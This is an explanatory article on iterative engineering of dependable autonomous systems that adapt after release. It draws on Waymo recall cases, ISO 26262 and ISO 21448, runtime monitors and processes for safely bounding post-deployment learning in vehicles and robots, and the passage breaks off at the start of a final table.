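# Iterative software development for dependable autonomous systems that learn and adapt after deployment

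## What the development cycle is for and the terms it uses

In iterative development for dependable autonomous systems, developers keep working on driverless cars, mobile robots and similar machines after release. They specify, train, test and approve a version, put it into service, watch how it behaves, and use what they find to build the next one. They do this because the machines operate in streets, hospitals and homes, which nobody can describe completely in advance. Some of the machines also change after release, because they learn while running or because their makers send them new software. A traffic incident from 2023 illustrates one full cycle.

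### Two collisions with one pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was improperly driving straight ahead in the shared center turn lane. It was pulling a backward-facing pickup truck that stuck out at an angle into the adjacent lane. A driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up from behind in the adjacent lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept driving, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had riders, the differences in speed were low, and no one was injured.

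Waymo gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software misjudged where the pickup would go next. A towed vehicle normally tracks behind the one that pulls it, but this pickup stayed at an angle because its rearmost wheels pointed to one side.

Waymo passed the case to its internal field safety process and wrote an update. It discussed the collisions with NHTSA on 15 December and began to install the new software on 20 December, nine days after the event. The last car received it on 12 January 2024. Waymo did not file the recall report until February, when all 444 affected units listed by NHTSA (2024) had already been repaired. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo explained that it filed to inform the public of an update it had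 already made.

The second collision is more instructive because both cars ran software with the same weakness, and the second car received no information from the first car's collision in time. People had to correct the software and release a new version, which then went to every car in the fleet. The affected software had been in service since March 2022, 21 months before this arrangement of vehicles exposed the weakness. By the time of the recall, the fleet had driven over 10 million miles without a driver.

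Neither of Waymo's accounts describes the tests that the new version passed. They also don't explain how Waymo checked that better predictions for one odd pickup had not worsened predictions for ordinary traffic. Engineers use the term "regression" for a case that the old version handled correctly but the new version gets wrong.

### The terms

*Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems* (Aniculaesei, 2024) defines an autonomous system as one that observes its environment, orients itself in it, and makes and carries out decisions without outside supervision. Such a system can also change its behaviour when something unanticipated happens. A merely automated system follows fixed rules to perform well-defined tasks and produces deterministic results.

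A system can change its behaviour in this sense without learning, as when a hospital robot takes another corridor because a bed blocks the first one. Adaptation after deployment is a broader term that covers any change in the system's behaviour after release, whether the system learns while running or receives a new version. The Waymo cars adapted by receiving a new version.

The specification is the written statement of what the system must and must not do, and in what conditions. A learning component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Learning components are hard to specify fully. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, give the example of pedestrian detection. It is easy to write that a car must detect pedestrians, but nobody knows how to write the same requirement for pixels, across every posture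 and every kind of light. The training data therefore defines some of the behaviour that a specification would otherwise define, and a reader of the specification cannot tell exactly what the component has learned.

In computing, dependability classically means the property of a system that justifies relying on its service. Computer scientists usually divide it into availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. In *Towards a Holistic Software Systems Engineering Approach for Dependable Autonomous Systems*, Aniculaesei, Grieser and colleagues (2018) use the word for safety, security and privacy, which they connect with manufacturers' product liability. A robotaxi that stops whenever it is unsure may do well on safety but badly on availability, which the 2018 definition does not list separately.

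Verification is checking whether a system meets its specification. Engineers do this with mathematical proofs about a model of the system and with tests of the real one. Validation is checking whether the specification, and the system built to it, suit the actual use. A car can pass every test derived from its specification and still hit the pickup if the specification did not cover a towed vehicle that travels at an angle. Aniculaesei extends validation to environment assumptions, which are statements about the surroundings that must hold for a proof or a safety argument to apply. For example, a robot's collision avoidance may rely on an assumed maximum speed for the people and objects around it.

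The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as places, roads, weather and times of day. An operator can change it without rewriting the driving software. In April 2026 a Waymo car encountered a flooded road. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

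### Faults, and systems that work as built

Two international standards for road vehicles divide hazards by source. One of them, ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction here means a failure, or behaviour that departs from the design intent in the requirements.

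Under ISO 26262, engineers first define the system and its boundaries, then identify the hazardous events a malfunction could cause. They rate each event by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation, and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine a safety integrity level from A (lowest) to D (highest). The engineers then set top-level safety goals and refine them into requirements for the system, its hardware and its software. They test in the opposite direction, from single software units up to the whole vehicle, and an independent party assesses the result before production. The process is called the V-model because diagrams show the requirements descending one side of a V and the tests rising up the other. To modify an existing system, engineers begin with an impact analysis to find out which phases and which parts of the safety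 plan the change affects.

ISO 21448, first published in 2019 as the preliminary specification ISO/PAS 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has failed. Aniculaesei illustrates it with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. Heavy rain can prevent the sensors from fully detecting the surroundings, the car ahead can brake more abruptly than the decision algorithm can handle, or the road can be too wet for the brakes to work well enough. In each case, every part works as built but the system is inadequate for the situation, which is known in the standard as a functional insufficiency. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by the people who operate the system.

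The standard sorts situations by whether the developers know of them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area A: the developers know the situation and the system copes. Development should enlarge this area. | Area B: the developers know that the system does not cope. Development should shrink this area. |
| **Unknown** | Area D: nobody has considered the situation, but the system would cope. | Area C: nobody has considered the situation and the system would not cope. Development should shrink this area too. |

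The towed pickup appears to have been in area C until 11 December 2023. Waymo's analysis moved it to area B, and the new release moved it to area A, provided the fix works as intended. Under ISO 21448, verification covers hazardous scenarios the developers already know, while validation covers unknown ones and evaluates whether the system causes unreasonable risk in real life. Nobody can list the scenarios in area C, so any claim about its size must be based on statistics or judgement.

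Aniculaesei treats the operational design domain as identical with area A. That is tidy, but I-am-designed-for-this and I-have-been-shown-safe-in-this are different claims.

The pickup was on a Phoenix street where Waymo had approved its cars to drive without a human driver. A domain that a company declares can therefore contain situations from all four areas.

Learning components also make it harder to tell which of the two standards applies. An engineer can call a missed pedestrian a malfunction only if the component violated a requirement. Aslam and colleagues point out that both standards presuppose exhaustive, well-defined requirements, which learned perception does not have. The Phoenix case looks like an insufficiency, since nothing in either car seems to have broken, but US recall paperwork uses the single word "defect" for both malfunctions and insufficiencies.

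### Three causes of critical situations

A research group at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, where Aniculaesei and Aslam also did their work, has spent years on monitors for autonomous systems in operation. *Dependable and Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a poster about the group's research, lists three main reasons why critical situations arise. It gives no examples, but cases that fit are not hard to find.

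- The design specification conflicts with what the system has learned. Aslam and colleagues describe a perception system that takes a picture of a car on a billboard for a real car. The vehicle may then manoeuvre to avoid an advertisement, which no requirement asked it to do.
- The description of the environment is incomplete. In May 2024 a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley, an event recorded in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Waymo updated the map as well as the software, which suggests that the stored description of the alley lacked something the car needed.
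- The specification leaves something out, deliberately or by accident. The car that met the flooded road in April 2026 detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. A plausible reading is that no requirement told it to stop on a road of that speed, though Waymo's filing gives no cause.

The categories overlap. The failure involving the towed pickup could have come from an incomplete description of the environment, or from a prediction component whose learned model of how towed vehicles move was too narrow. The repair depends on the cause, because filling a gap in the training data takes different work from adding a missing requirement.

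The Clausthal group sees the same assumption behind all three, that developers must be able to describe the system and its environment fully. Developers can do this for a factory robot in a walled-off area that people may not enter while the power is on, but not for a robot that uses a stored map to drive through a hospital. Aniculaesei notes that such a map omits temporary features, goes out of date as things move, and contains only approximate measurements.

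### Evidence for one version, in described conditions

The main difficulty is that every proof, test result and mile of driving is evidence about one version of the system under the conditions at the time. Both the version and the conditions change after release.

When Waymo replaced its software in December 2023, the miles its cars had already driven became evidence about an earlier version. Much of that evidence presumably still applied, since the update addressed a narrow problem, but someone has to argue which parts do and why. Gathering all the evidence again is not feasible. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate that validating a function such as highway driving may take more than 6.62 billion kilometres of testing. By December 2025, Waymo reported over 100 million miles (about 160 million kilometres) of fully autonomous driving, which is roughly a fortieth of that estimate and was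 driven on a succession of versions.

Conditions can change even when the software stays the same. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

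Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Fortune (2025), saw no software failure in the cars themselves and called the episode an "operational management failure". That distinction is fair, but the original evidence still no longer applied. The checks had worked under conditions that included the size of the fleet and the capacity to answer its requests, and both the fleet and the outage exceeded those conditions.

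Aniculaesei describes a general pattern in which engineers prove the design correct and the finished system passes its tests, but a hazard still appears because an assumption about the environment is no longer true. A monitor that checks only the system's requirements will not detect this, because the assumption must be written down before a monitor can compare the surroundings with it.

A fix also has to work in new conditions. Waymo had resumed service in San Antonio by September 2026 with software that was better at detecting floodwater, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). On 18 November, two of its cars ran into trouble on flooded streets in San Francisco, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). It is not clear whether the same weakness was involved.

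Each update to a system removes some of the support that earlier testing gave. How much it removes depends on what changed and on how well the developer can show that the rest stayed the same. Never changing the system would preserve the evidence for it, but the system would then make the same wrong prediction about the next pickup towed at an angle, and the streets would keep changing.

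## Organising the cycle from development to operation and back

When a developer changes a released system, someone has to work out which requirements, tests and approvals the change affects. A process model sets the order of that work. Automotive safety engineers usually start from the V-model, which ISO 26262 follows, and several newer processes for learning systems extend it into a loop.

### The V-model and where it breaks

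*Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2025), a German text on designing automated vehicles, traces the V-model to software projects at NASA.

*Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Mauritz, 2019) takes a lane change assistant for German motorways through such a process. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) cites one of the assistant's safety requirements. The assistant must not start moving into the left lane if a vehicle approaching from behind in that lane is travelling more than 5 metres per second (18 km/h) faster than the assistant's car.

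On the left side of the V, engineers divide this rule among the parts of the system. The perception software has to measure the speed of cars behind, and the planning software has to hold back the manoeuvre. Each test on the right side corresponds to a step at the same level on the left. A road test checks the 5 metres per second rule, while a unit test may check one calculation inside it. The written requirements also let a carmaker buy parts from several suppliers, each of which builds to a precise section of the specification.

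This arrangement requires a written specification on the left for each test on the right. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, point out that the classical process starts from a specification that must be complete and correct, though engineers rarely achieve that. Developers of a learning component start instead from a large data set, which may have gaps or contain wrong examples. The 5 metres per second rule is easy to test, but the left side has no comparable rule for testing the neural network that has to notice the approaching car.

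*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) reports a broader objection from Philip Koopman, that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. Probability can't be the whole obstacle, since safety engineers already work with failure rates for hardware. But an error rate for learned perception holds only for the mix of situations in the test data, and nobody knows exactly how well that mix matches conditions on the road.

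Retraining also makes it harder to limit testing. In a conventional system, engineers can often replace one part and repeat only the tests that depend on it. *Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, describes machine learning by the principle "changing one thing changes everything". New examples of towed pickups may alter what a network does with ordinary trucks, so the developer can't assume that a small change in the data needs only a small set of tests.

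The V-model also ends at release, and recent extensions differ in how far they cover operation. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adds a safety argument that develops along with the design, but leaves the operation phase to future work. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), monitoring results may lead engineers to update the requirements or test plans. This is closer to a cycle, but the word "may" does not specify which results require engineers to start a new iteration.

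### The three stages of the Clausthal process

In 2018, Aniculaesei and colleagues at Clausthal proposed connecting development and operation through runtime monitors, which are programs that check the running system against stated conditions. Their text, which they called a "vision paper", presents an approach, some early results and research goals rather than an evaluation of a finished process. One aim of the proposal was to show users how much confidence the system deserves while they are using it.

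The process uses two monitors. A function monitor checks whether the behaviour meets the requirements, and a situation monitor checks whether developers covered the current situation during development. The group calls the two monitors, together with the safe reaction they trigger, a dependability cage.

**Developers build and train the monitors alongside the system.** They start from requirements, models and test cases, which TU Clausthal's poster of the process labels "incomplete development artifacts". They derive the function monitor from the requirements and fill the situation monitor's memory with the situations they have tested. The output is a tested system with its monitors.

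Mauritz also uses the function monitor to judge the simulated tests, so the same checks apply in the simulator and on the road. This saves work and makes the results comparable, but a mistake in a requirement can pass unnoticed in both places.

Observing and stabilising the system in operation requires live sensor data, the system's own decisions, and the knowledge from development. If a monitor detects a problem, software on the vehicle immediately starts a safe reaction and saves a field record (the data from around the event) as evidence for later.

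People also act in this stage. In the version Aslam and colleagues describe, a remote operator takes over responsibility when the vehicle can't resolve a problem. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the vehicle remotely or send someone to it, and must confirm that the problem is over before responsibility returns to the vehicle. Similarly, a 2021 German law allows vehicles without a driver on board in areas approved in advance, but only if a technical supervisor continuously monitors them and can stop them or authorise manoeuvres.

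**Developers analyse the records and improve the development artefacts.** They use raw field data to separate situations in which the system behaved wrongly from situations they had never tested. This produces better requirements, tests and training data for the next round of development. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) explain in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* that the new material also improves the monitors, by providing test cases for the function monitor and training data for the situation monitor. Because the monitors change too, a drop in alarms can mean either a better system or a more permissive monitor, so operators should interpret alarm counts with care.

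The poster shows no approval step between the improved artefacts and the next release. Anyone who adopts the process has to add one.

### How much of the three-stage process has been tried

The Clausthal group has tested parts of the process in separate projects. Mauritz completed the whole loop early on, using recorded traffic. He ran the monitors on hand-made test cases, simulations with random traffic, and recordings from German motorways. He then built new test cases from what the monitors had found in the recordings, tested the assistant on them, and ran the monitors again with the larger store of known situations. Because recorded traffic can't react to the assistant, this setup could not show how other drivers would respond to its decisions.

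The 2023 evaluation, part of a project on parcel delivery, used a model car in a laboratory and a full-size vehicle on a test track. It covered the function monitor and the handover to a remote driver. The project had not implemented the situation monitor, so nothing in the trial could detect that a situation was untested.

Aslam and colleagues completed one cycle with a real car in a Clausthal car park. An actor lay on the ground in the path of a Volkswagen ID.3. The training data contained pedestrians, but none lying down. The situation monitor flagged the scene, which triggered an emergency stop and a recording. The researchers retrained the perception model with the recorded data and repeated the scene. This time the model recognised a pedestrian, and the monitor did not raise an alarm or trigger an emergency stop.

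The demonstration shows that a record from the car can be used in training to change what the car recognises. It also shows a risk, because success in the second run meant that a protective reaction no longer occurred while a person still lay in the road. Safety then depended on the ordinary driving software braking for a pedestrian it now recognised. The researchers do not report testing this, or whether the retrained model still handled other pedestrians as well as before. They describe the trial as a qualitative assessment, and say that they evaluated each monitor separately and have not yet validated the planned switch to a simpler perception system without machine learning.

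### Processes with a loop inside the running system

Unlike the Clausthal process, in which only developers make permanent improvements, the Ensemble Development Life Cycle (EDLC) also lets the system change itself. The EDLC came out of the European research project ASCENS. An ensemble is a group of cooperating machines or programs, such as a robot swarm. *Towards Systematically Engineering Autonomous Systems using Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Wirsing and Belzner, 2023) describes three connected cycles.

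In the development cycle, people write requirements, build models and programs, and verify and validate them. In the operations cycle, the system monitors itself and its surroundings, interprets what it observes, and adapts. It may adjust a control parameter, add a function, or change its own architecture. An evolutionary cycle connects the two by bringing new software into operation, sometimes without a shutdown, and returning data to the developers. Those data may start a new development cycle, in which the developers use them to redesign, reverify and redeploy the software.

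The developers also specify an adaptation domain, the range of environments, goals and adverse conditions in which the system should keep working correctly while it adapts. This is useful because it states which conditions the evidence is meant to cover. But the operations cycle can change the system without a release, so an individual change may take effect without anyone's approval. Ritz and colleagues note that ASCENS relies strongly on formal verification and calls for proofs of correct behaviour even for the adapted parts. They also criticise the EDLC for defining only loosely how ordinary development and self-adaptation interact. This is a serious omission for a manager who must decide whether a recent adjustment invalidates earlier tests.

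Developers have used the EDLC for robot swarms, a peer-to-peer cloud and electric mobility applications. Wirsing and Belzner's variant, AIDL, adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error or plan their actions while running. It adds a digital twin, a simulation model of the environment. The system trains on the twin, the developers validate the system statistically in simulation, and the running system uses the twin to plan its next step. Wirsing and Belzner warn that an algorithm may behave badly if its model does not match reality. Since training, validation and planning can all depend on the same twin, an error in it could distort the training and then go undetected in validation. They illustrate AIDL with two existing case studies, one of which is a robot that plans online.

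In FOCETA, another European research project, "continuous engineering" means a cycle between design with virtual testing and deployment with operation. Engineers develop the learning components in one line of work and integrate them with conventional components in another. They write formal requirements where they can and use monitors to check them in simulation and in the deployed system. A safety violation in a test, a new requirement or a newly discovered security threat can prompt an update. Engineers also feed data on the situations the system encountered back into the requirements and simulations.

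FOCETA also examines how to replace a neural network with an updated version. Before the new network takes over, engineers can check mathematically whether its outputs are sufficiently similar to the old network's for the same inputs. For a classifier, this might mean that both always choose the same top category. The check addresses regressions directly, but a network that fixes an error must differ from the old one somewhere, and not every other guarantee about the old network carries over to a similar one. The project's tools support the decision to release an update but do not determine who should make it. The project applied its methods to three systems from the automotive and medical fields.

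### A V-model that starts again

In *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) keep the V shape but join its ends to make an iterative data-based V-model. It begins with the operational design domain, which in their example covers a car driving on German motorways at up to 120 km/h, among other vehicles travelling at up to 160 km/h.

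The engineers translate this domain into requirements for each function and then into requirements for data. For example, the driving system needs perception data reaching at least 200 metres ahead and behind, while the detector for the car's laser scanner must cover 150 metres and deliver results ten times a second. Before anyone generates the training and test data, the engineers also specify what it must contain, such as traffic jams, fog or animals on the road. Keeping these requirements separate from the data lets them check later whether the requirements or the data were wrong.

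Most training begins in simulation. The developers then test the system in five increasingly realistic settings:

1. simulated test data
2. recorded real data, after they have used other real data to adjust the system
3. real traffic, with the system's outputs disconnected from the controls
4. a closed course, with the system in control
5. wider trials on the road

After deployment, monitoring continues, and the developers compare performance with acceptance criteria taken from the safety argument. A deficiency starts a new cycle.

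The process includes a method for finding where to restart. Suppose the detector misses a deer. If the data requirements included deer but the dataset did not represent them properly, the engineers must repair the dataset. If the data requirements left deer out although a higher-level requirement covered them, the engineers must correct the data requirements and everything that follows from them. A car approaching at 200 km/h, which is possible on motorways without a speed limit, would fall outside the example's domain, so the engineers would have to return to the top level. The method works only if the engineers can tell which level covers a case, and they may disagree about whether the requirements cover, for example, a deer half hidden by fog.

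Ullrich and colleagues expect simulated data to reveal some unknown dangers early, because engineers can combine known conditions in ways they have never seen on the road. This seems right for such combinations, but it is less convincing for a case like the towed pickup in Phoenix if nobody thought to simulate a trailer travelling at an angle.

They insist that if monitoring exposes a previously unknown danger that has had, or could have, catastrophic consequences, the system must lose its approval and go through development and assurance again from the beginning. They compare this with what happened to the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its vehicles hit a pedestrian in California. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025), a literature review on rapid development of automated driving, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately withdrew Cruise's permits for testing and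 deployment. The review treats the case as a warning against releasing a system without enough confidence and fallback measures, even though competition pushes companies towards continuous development.

The iterative data-based V-model remains a proposal. Ullrich and colleagues sketch its use at three levels, from a complete driving system down to a single detector, and call the illustration academic. They also leave the safety argument to each user, so the process is widely applicable, but following it does not by itself produce a safe system.

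### What Waymo and Tesla do

Two companies have applied their own cycles to large fleets. Ullrich and colleagues summarise both from outside.

Waymo's safety determination lifecycle covers hazards from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. The San Francisco power cut, for example, would belong largely to operation. Waymo sets acceptance criteria for each of the three. Before deployment, it uses simulation and test driving to predict whether the system will meet them. After deployment, it compares the predictions with real performance and changes the system when it finds gaps or new hazards. Waymo also revises the process itself, so each iteration has one V for the product and another for the methods that produce it.

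Waymo reviews its case for release top-down, checking whether the criteria and arguments are suitable, and bottom-up, checking whether the evidence is sound and representative. This addresses whether the evidence for the next version should be believed, which the Clausthal process leaves open, although Waymo itself sets the criteria.

The lifecycle supports a working robotaxi service, so it has a kind of evidence that a research proposal lacks. But good fleet performance can't show how much the process contributed compared with the sensors, maps or engineers. Ullrich and colleagues describe uncertainty as falling and confidence as growing while the system scales. The power cut is a reason to be cautious about this description, because the fleet's growth had weakened the earlier evidence.

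Tesla's data engine focuses on improving neural networks. Developers train a network on an initial dataset and run it silently in customers' cars, where it makes predictions without controlling the vehicle. More than 200 software triggers detect signs of error in predictions about the position, speed or acceleration of surrounding objects. When a trigger fires, the system can collect the relevant data, much of which is labelled automatically by software. The developers then extend their tests, retrain and evaluate the network, and send it back to the cars for another silent trial.

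A trigger in this process selects data but does not by itself oblige Tesla to withdraw a version or begin a new approval. The process has the advantage of scale, because a large fleet driven by customers can supply rare cases that a small test fleet might take years to meet, whereas a hospital with six delivery robots has no such supply. The triggers miss any error that does not leave one of the signs their designers chose to look for.

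Safety evidence matters most when the software moves from silent testing to controlling the car. Ullrich and colleagues found that Tesla had given no further information about its safety argument for that step. The data engine is a well-developed way to improve a learning component, but outsiders can't judge from the published account how Tesla approves a release.

### Choosing a process

A developer can combine these processes. A robot maker might use the classical V-model for the brakes, the stages of Ullrich and colleagues for learned perception, Clausthal's monitors during operation, and a review like Waymo's before each release. The developer still has to name a person or body with the authority to refuse a release, because most of the process descriptions don't specify one.

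| Process | Suitable when | What starts a new cycle | What comes back | Who approves release | How far tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical V-model | Requirements are complete and changes are rare | A planned modification | Test failures | Under ISO 26262, the manufacturer after an independent assessment | Decades of industrial use |
| Clausthal's three stages | Untested situations are the main worry | Records of wrong behaviour or untested situations | Field data for requirements, tests, training and monitors | Not specified | Parts tested; one full turn in a car park |
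| EDLC | The system must adapt while running | Data from monitoring and the system's own analysis | Data for redesign and renewed verification | Not specified; some changes happen without a release | Used for robot swarms, cloud and electric mobility |
| FOCETA | Engineers can state many requirements formally | Violations, new requirements or security threats | Situations and monitoring results | Not specified | Applied to three automotive and medical systems |
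| Iterative data-based V-model | Learned and conventional parts need one common process | A deficiency against the acceptance criteria | Causes of errors, traced to a level of the specification | Left to the user's safety argument | Proposed and sketched only |
| Waymo's lifecycle | One company controls both the vehicles and the service | Gaps or hazards found after deployment | Real performance compared with predictions | Waymo, against its own criteria | In use in a robotaxi service |
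| Tesla's data engine | A large fleet can collect data for a learning component | Errors that the software triggers detect | Selected and automatically labelled driving data | Not explained in the published account | In use across customers' cars |

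## Deciding what the system may change after release

Under any development process, someone has to decide what may change between one approval and the next. A system with more freedom to change can adapt better to its surroundings, but less of the earlier evidence will still apply to it. Even a small learned change can matter a great deal, for example in a hospital delivery robot.

### A robot that learns to follow more closely

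Suppose the robot drives at 2 metres per second and often has to follow people and beds along corridors. It learns that a shorter gap gets its deliveries done sooner. Its developers have set a minimum gap of 2 metres, which they worked out from the distance the robot needs to stop. If whatever is ahead stops dead, a robot at speed $v$ keeps going for its reaction time $t$ and then brakes at a constant rate $a$, so it needs

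$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 2 m/s, the robot travels 1 m during its 0.5 s reaction time and another 1 m while braking at 2 m/s², so a gap of 2 m is just enough. On a wet floor it may brake at only 1 m/s², which doubles the braking distance to 2 m and the gap it needs to 3 m. If it still kept to the 2 m limit, it would hit the person ahead at about 1.4 m/s.

The limit was sound in the dry corridors where the developers tested it. But it relied on the environment assumption that the robot can always brake at 2 m/s², and more tests there would not have exposed the problem.

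Learning makes this worse. Suppose the robot left the factory with a gap of 3.5 m, which let it stop on a wet floor, although nobody had required or tested this. As it learns to shorten the gap to 2 m, it loses that safety margin. The loss is easy to miss because the robot obeys the rule at every step and nobody had written the margin down.

### From a frozen model to unrestricted learning

**A frozen model gives the system the least freedom to change.** The learned parts stay fixed in operation, and developers replace them only with tested releases. Every robot runs a known version, and the evidence for that version applies until the next release, as long as the conditions hold. However, fixes must wait for the next release, which is why a second Waymo car could hit the same pickup in Phoenix. Developers can still change behavior through new software, as Waymo did in 2026 to change how its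 cars handle floodwater.

Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, point out that even sending changes to critical software over the air goes against standard engineering practice.

Which part a release changes also matters. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), researchers steered a humanoid robot by remote control, recorded 157 runs, and used the recordings to retrain its safety filter, the software that keeps the robot away from obstacles. They retrained the filter offline, not while the robot was walking. But the robot's safety depends on this filter, and evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

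**Bounded tuning lets the system adjust a few parameters within fixed limits.** The delivery robot might choose any gap between 2 m and 4 m and change nothing else. Wirsing and Belzner classify changes to control parameters as weak adaptation and changes to the system's architecture as strong adaptation.

Tuning can adapt a robot to one hospital's corridors without a new release. The earlier evidence still applies if the developers tested the whole permitted range. This is manageable for the gap, because a shorter gap is always riskier and they can concentrate on the lower limit. But ten parameters with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, and the riskiest may be hard to find.

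A commercial example is the cruise control that Hyundai Motor Group announced in 2019 for future vehicles. It learns how a particular driver follows, accelerates and brakes. According to Gardner Web's *Hyundai Touts AI-Based Cruise Control*, the system continuously updates what it has learned, but Hyundai programmed it not to pick up unsafe habits. IOL's *Hyundai develops cruise control with artificial intelligence* explains that the system might keep a short gap in slow city traffic and a longer one on a highway, and also takes driving conditions into account. Accounting for conditions is important because a single minimum gap for all weather would have the same weakness as the robot's 2 m rule.

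**Learning under a runtime shield is a larger step.** The learned controller may change while the system runs, but a separate program checks its actions and overrides the unsafe ones. Learning invalidates earlier evidence about the controller, but evidence about the shield remains valid as long as the shield doesn't change and its assumptions hold.

In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to trot and jump in simulation, then let it continue learning. They froze the original network and trained only a small add-on, which cut the number of adjustable parameters by about 99%. If a safety filter predicted that the robot would tilt too far, a recovery controller took over and brought it back to a stable stance.

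The researchers counted falls and other mechanical failures during learning and averaged them over four runs:

| What could change | Safety filter | Failures, trotting | Failures, jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | No | 14.25 | 69 |
| The whole network | Yes | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Only the small add-on | Yes | 0 | 2 |

The text gives 27 but the table gives 17.5, and it is unclear whether these failures happened in simulation or on the real robot. Still, the filter alone did not prevent all failures. Limiting what the system could change seems to have mattered as much as checking its actions.

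On the real robot, an hour of learning improved the jump more with the add-on than with full retraining. But the robot worked on flat ground in a laboratory, with cameras measuring its exact position. Daneshmand and colleagues also had to define the safe region by hand, because regions learned in simulation did not match the real robot's physics.

Developers can also fit the learner to a shield already in service. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) keeps a humanoid's existing filter and retrains the controller to work well with it. This order is better for the evidence, since the part that enforces safety does not change.

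**Unrestricted learning removes both the limits and the shield.** The system can in principle adapt to anything, including situations for which nobody thought to provide a parameter. But it may also lose old skills as it gains new ones, so almost none of the earlier evidence about its behaviour still applies, except evidence about things that learning cannot alter, such as the top speed of the motors. The 69 failures in the jumping experiment show the risk for a machine that has to stay upright.

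Few if any safety-critical products appear to use unrestricted learning. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page from the Munich research institute fortiss, describes continuously self-learning systems as unreliable and unsafe, and states that they cannot be authorised under current practices and standards. Hyundai's cruise control doesn't contradict this, because Hyundai restricts what it may learn.

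A developer can give the system different amounts of freedom to change at different times. *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2018) recommends an "adaptation cooldown", which allows the system to change less at the customer's site than in development, and less in operation than during deployment. If the system seems to need a drastic change, a person should step in first. These restrictions make it harder for the system to accidentally undo something its developers got right.

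### Why a more adaptive system may break the specification

Adaptivity is not a form of dependability, although both involve coping with difficult conditions. In the ASCENS project, Bruni, Corradini and colleagues distinguish black-box adaptation, which an observer can see from outside, from white-box adaptation, which concerns the mechanism inside. Other ASCENS researchers defined adaptivity from the outside, by whether a system meets its goals across a set of environments.

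Gabor and colleagues restate the definition. An adaptation domain $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of pairs, each made up of an environment $E$ and a goal $\gamma$. A system $S$ can adapt to the domain if it meets the goal in every pair:

$$S \Vdash \mathcal{A} \iff S \otimes E \models \gamma \quad \text{for every } (E,\gamma) \in \mathcal{A}$$

Here $S \otimes E$ means the system working in that environment, and $\models$ means "satisfies". A second system $S'$ is at least as adaptive as $S$ if it can adapt to every domain under consideration that $S$ can adapt to.

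Suppose the robot's goal is to deliver within ten minutes in two dry corridors, one quiet and one busy. With its factory gap of 3.5 m, it is on time only in the quiet corridor, because people keep cutting in front of it in the busy one. After it learns to keep a gap of 1.5 m, it is on time in both. It has become more adaptive by the definition, but it can no longer stop in time on a dry floor. The goal covered only punctuality and omitted the safe gap that the specification required.

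The obvious fix is to add the safety rule to the goal. Gabor and colleagues do this by replacing $\gamma$ with $\gamma \wedge \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a constraint such as "the robot can always stop before it hits anything". Under this new goal, the robot with the 1.5 m gap fails in both corridors.

A robot with a 2 m gap passes in both corridors if it is also on time, so it still counts as more adaptive than the factory version. But it can't stop on a wet floor, which the factory version could. The definition misses this loss because neither corridor was wet. "More adaptive" is therefore meaningful only relative to a list of environments and goals, and that list is incomplete in the same ways as any other specification.

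The definition also leaves out what happens during the change, when a robot that behaves safely before and after learning can still hurt someone. In the formal model of *Adaptability Checking in Multi-Level Complex Systems* (2014), a system moving from one mode to another is free of its usual constraints, except for a condition that the designer may leave empty.

### When learning and the rules disagree

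If a robot's learned behaviour conflicts with its rules, the developers first have to find out which one is at fault. There are three possibilities, and each needs a different repair.

| Conflict | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
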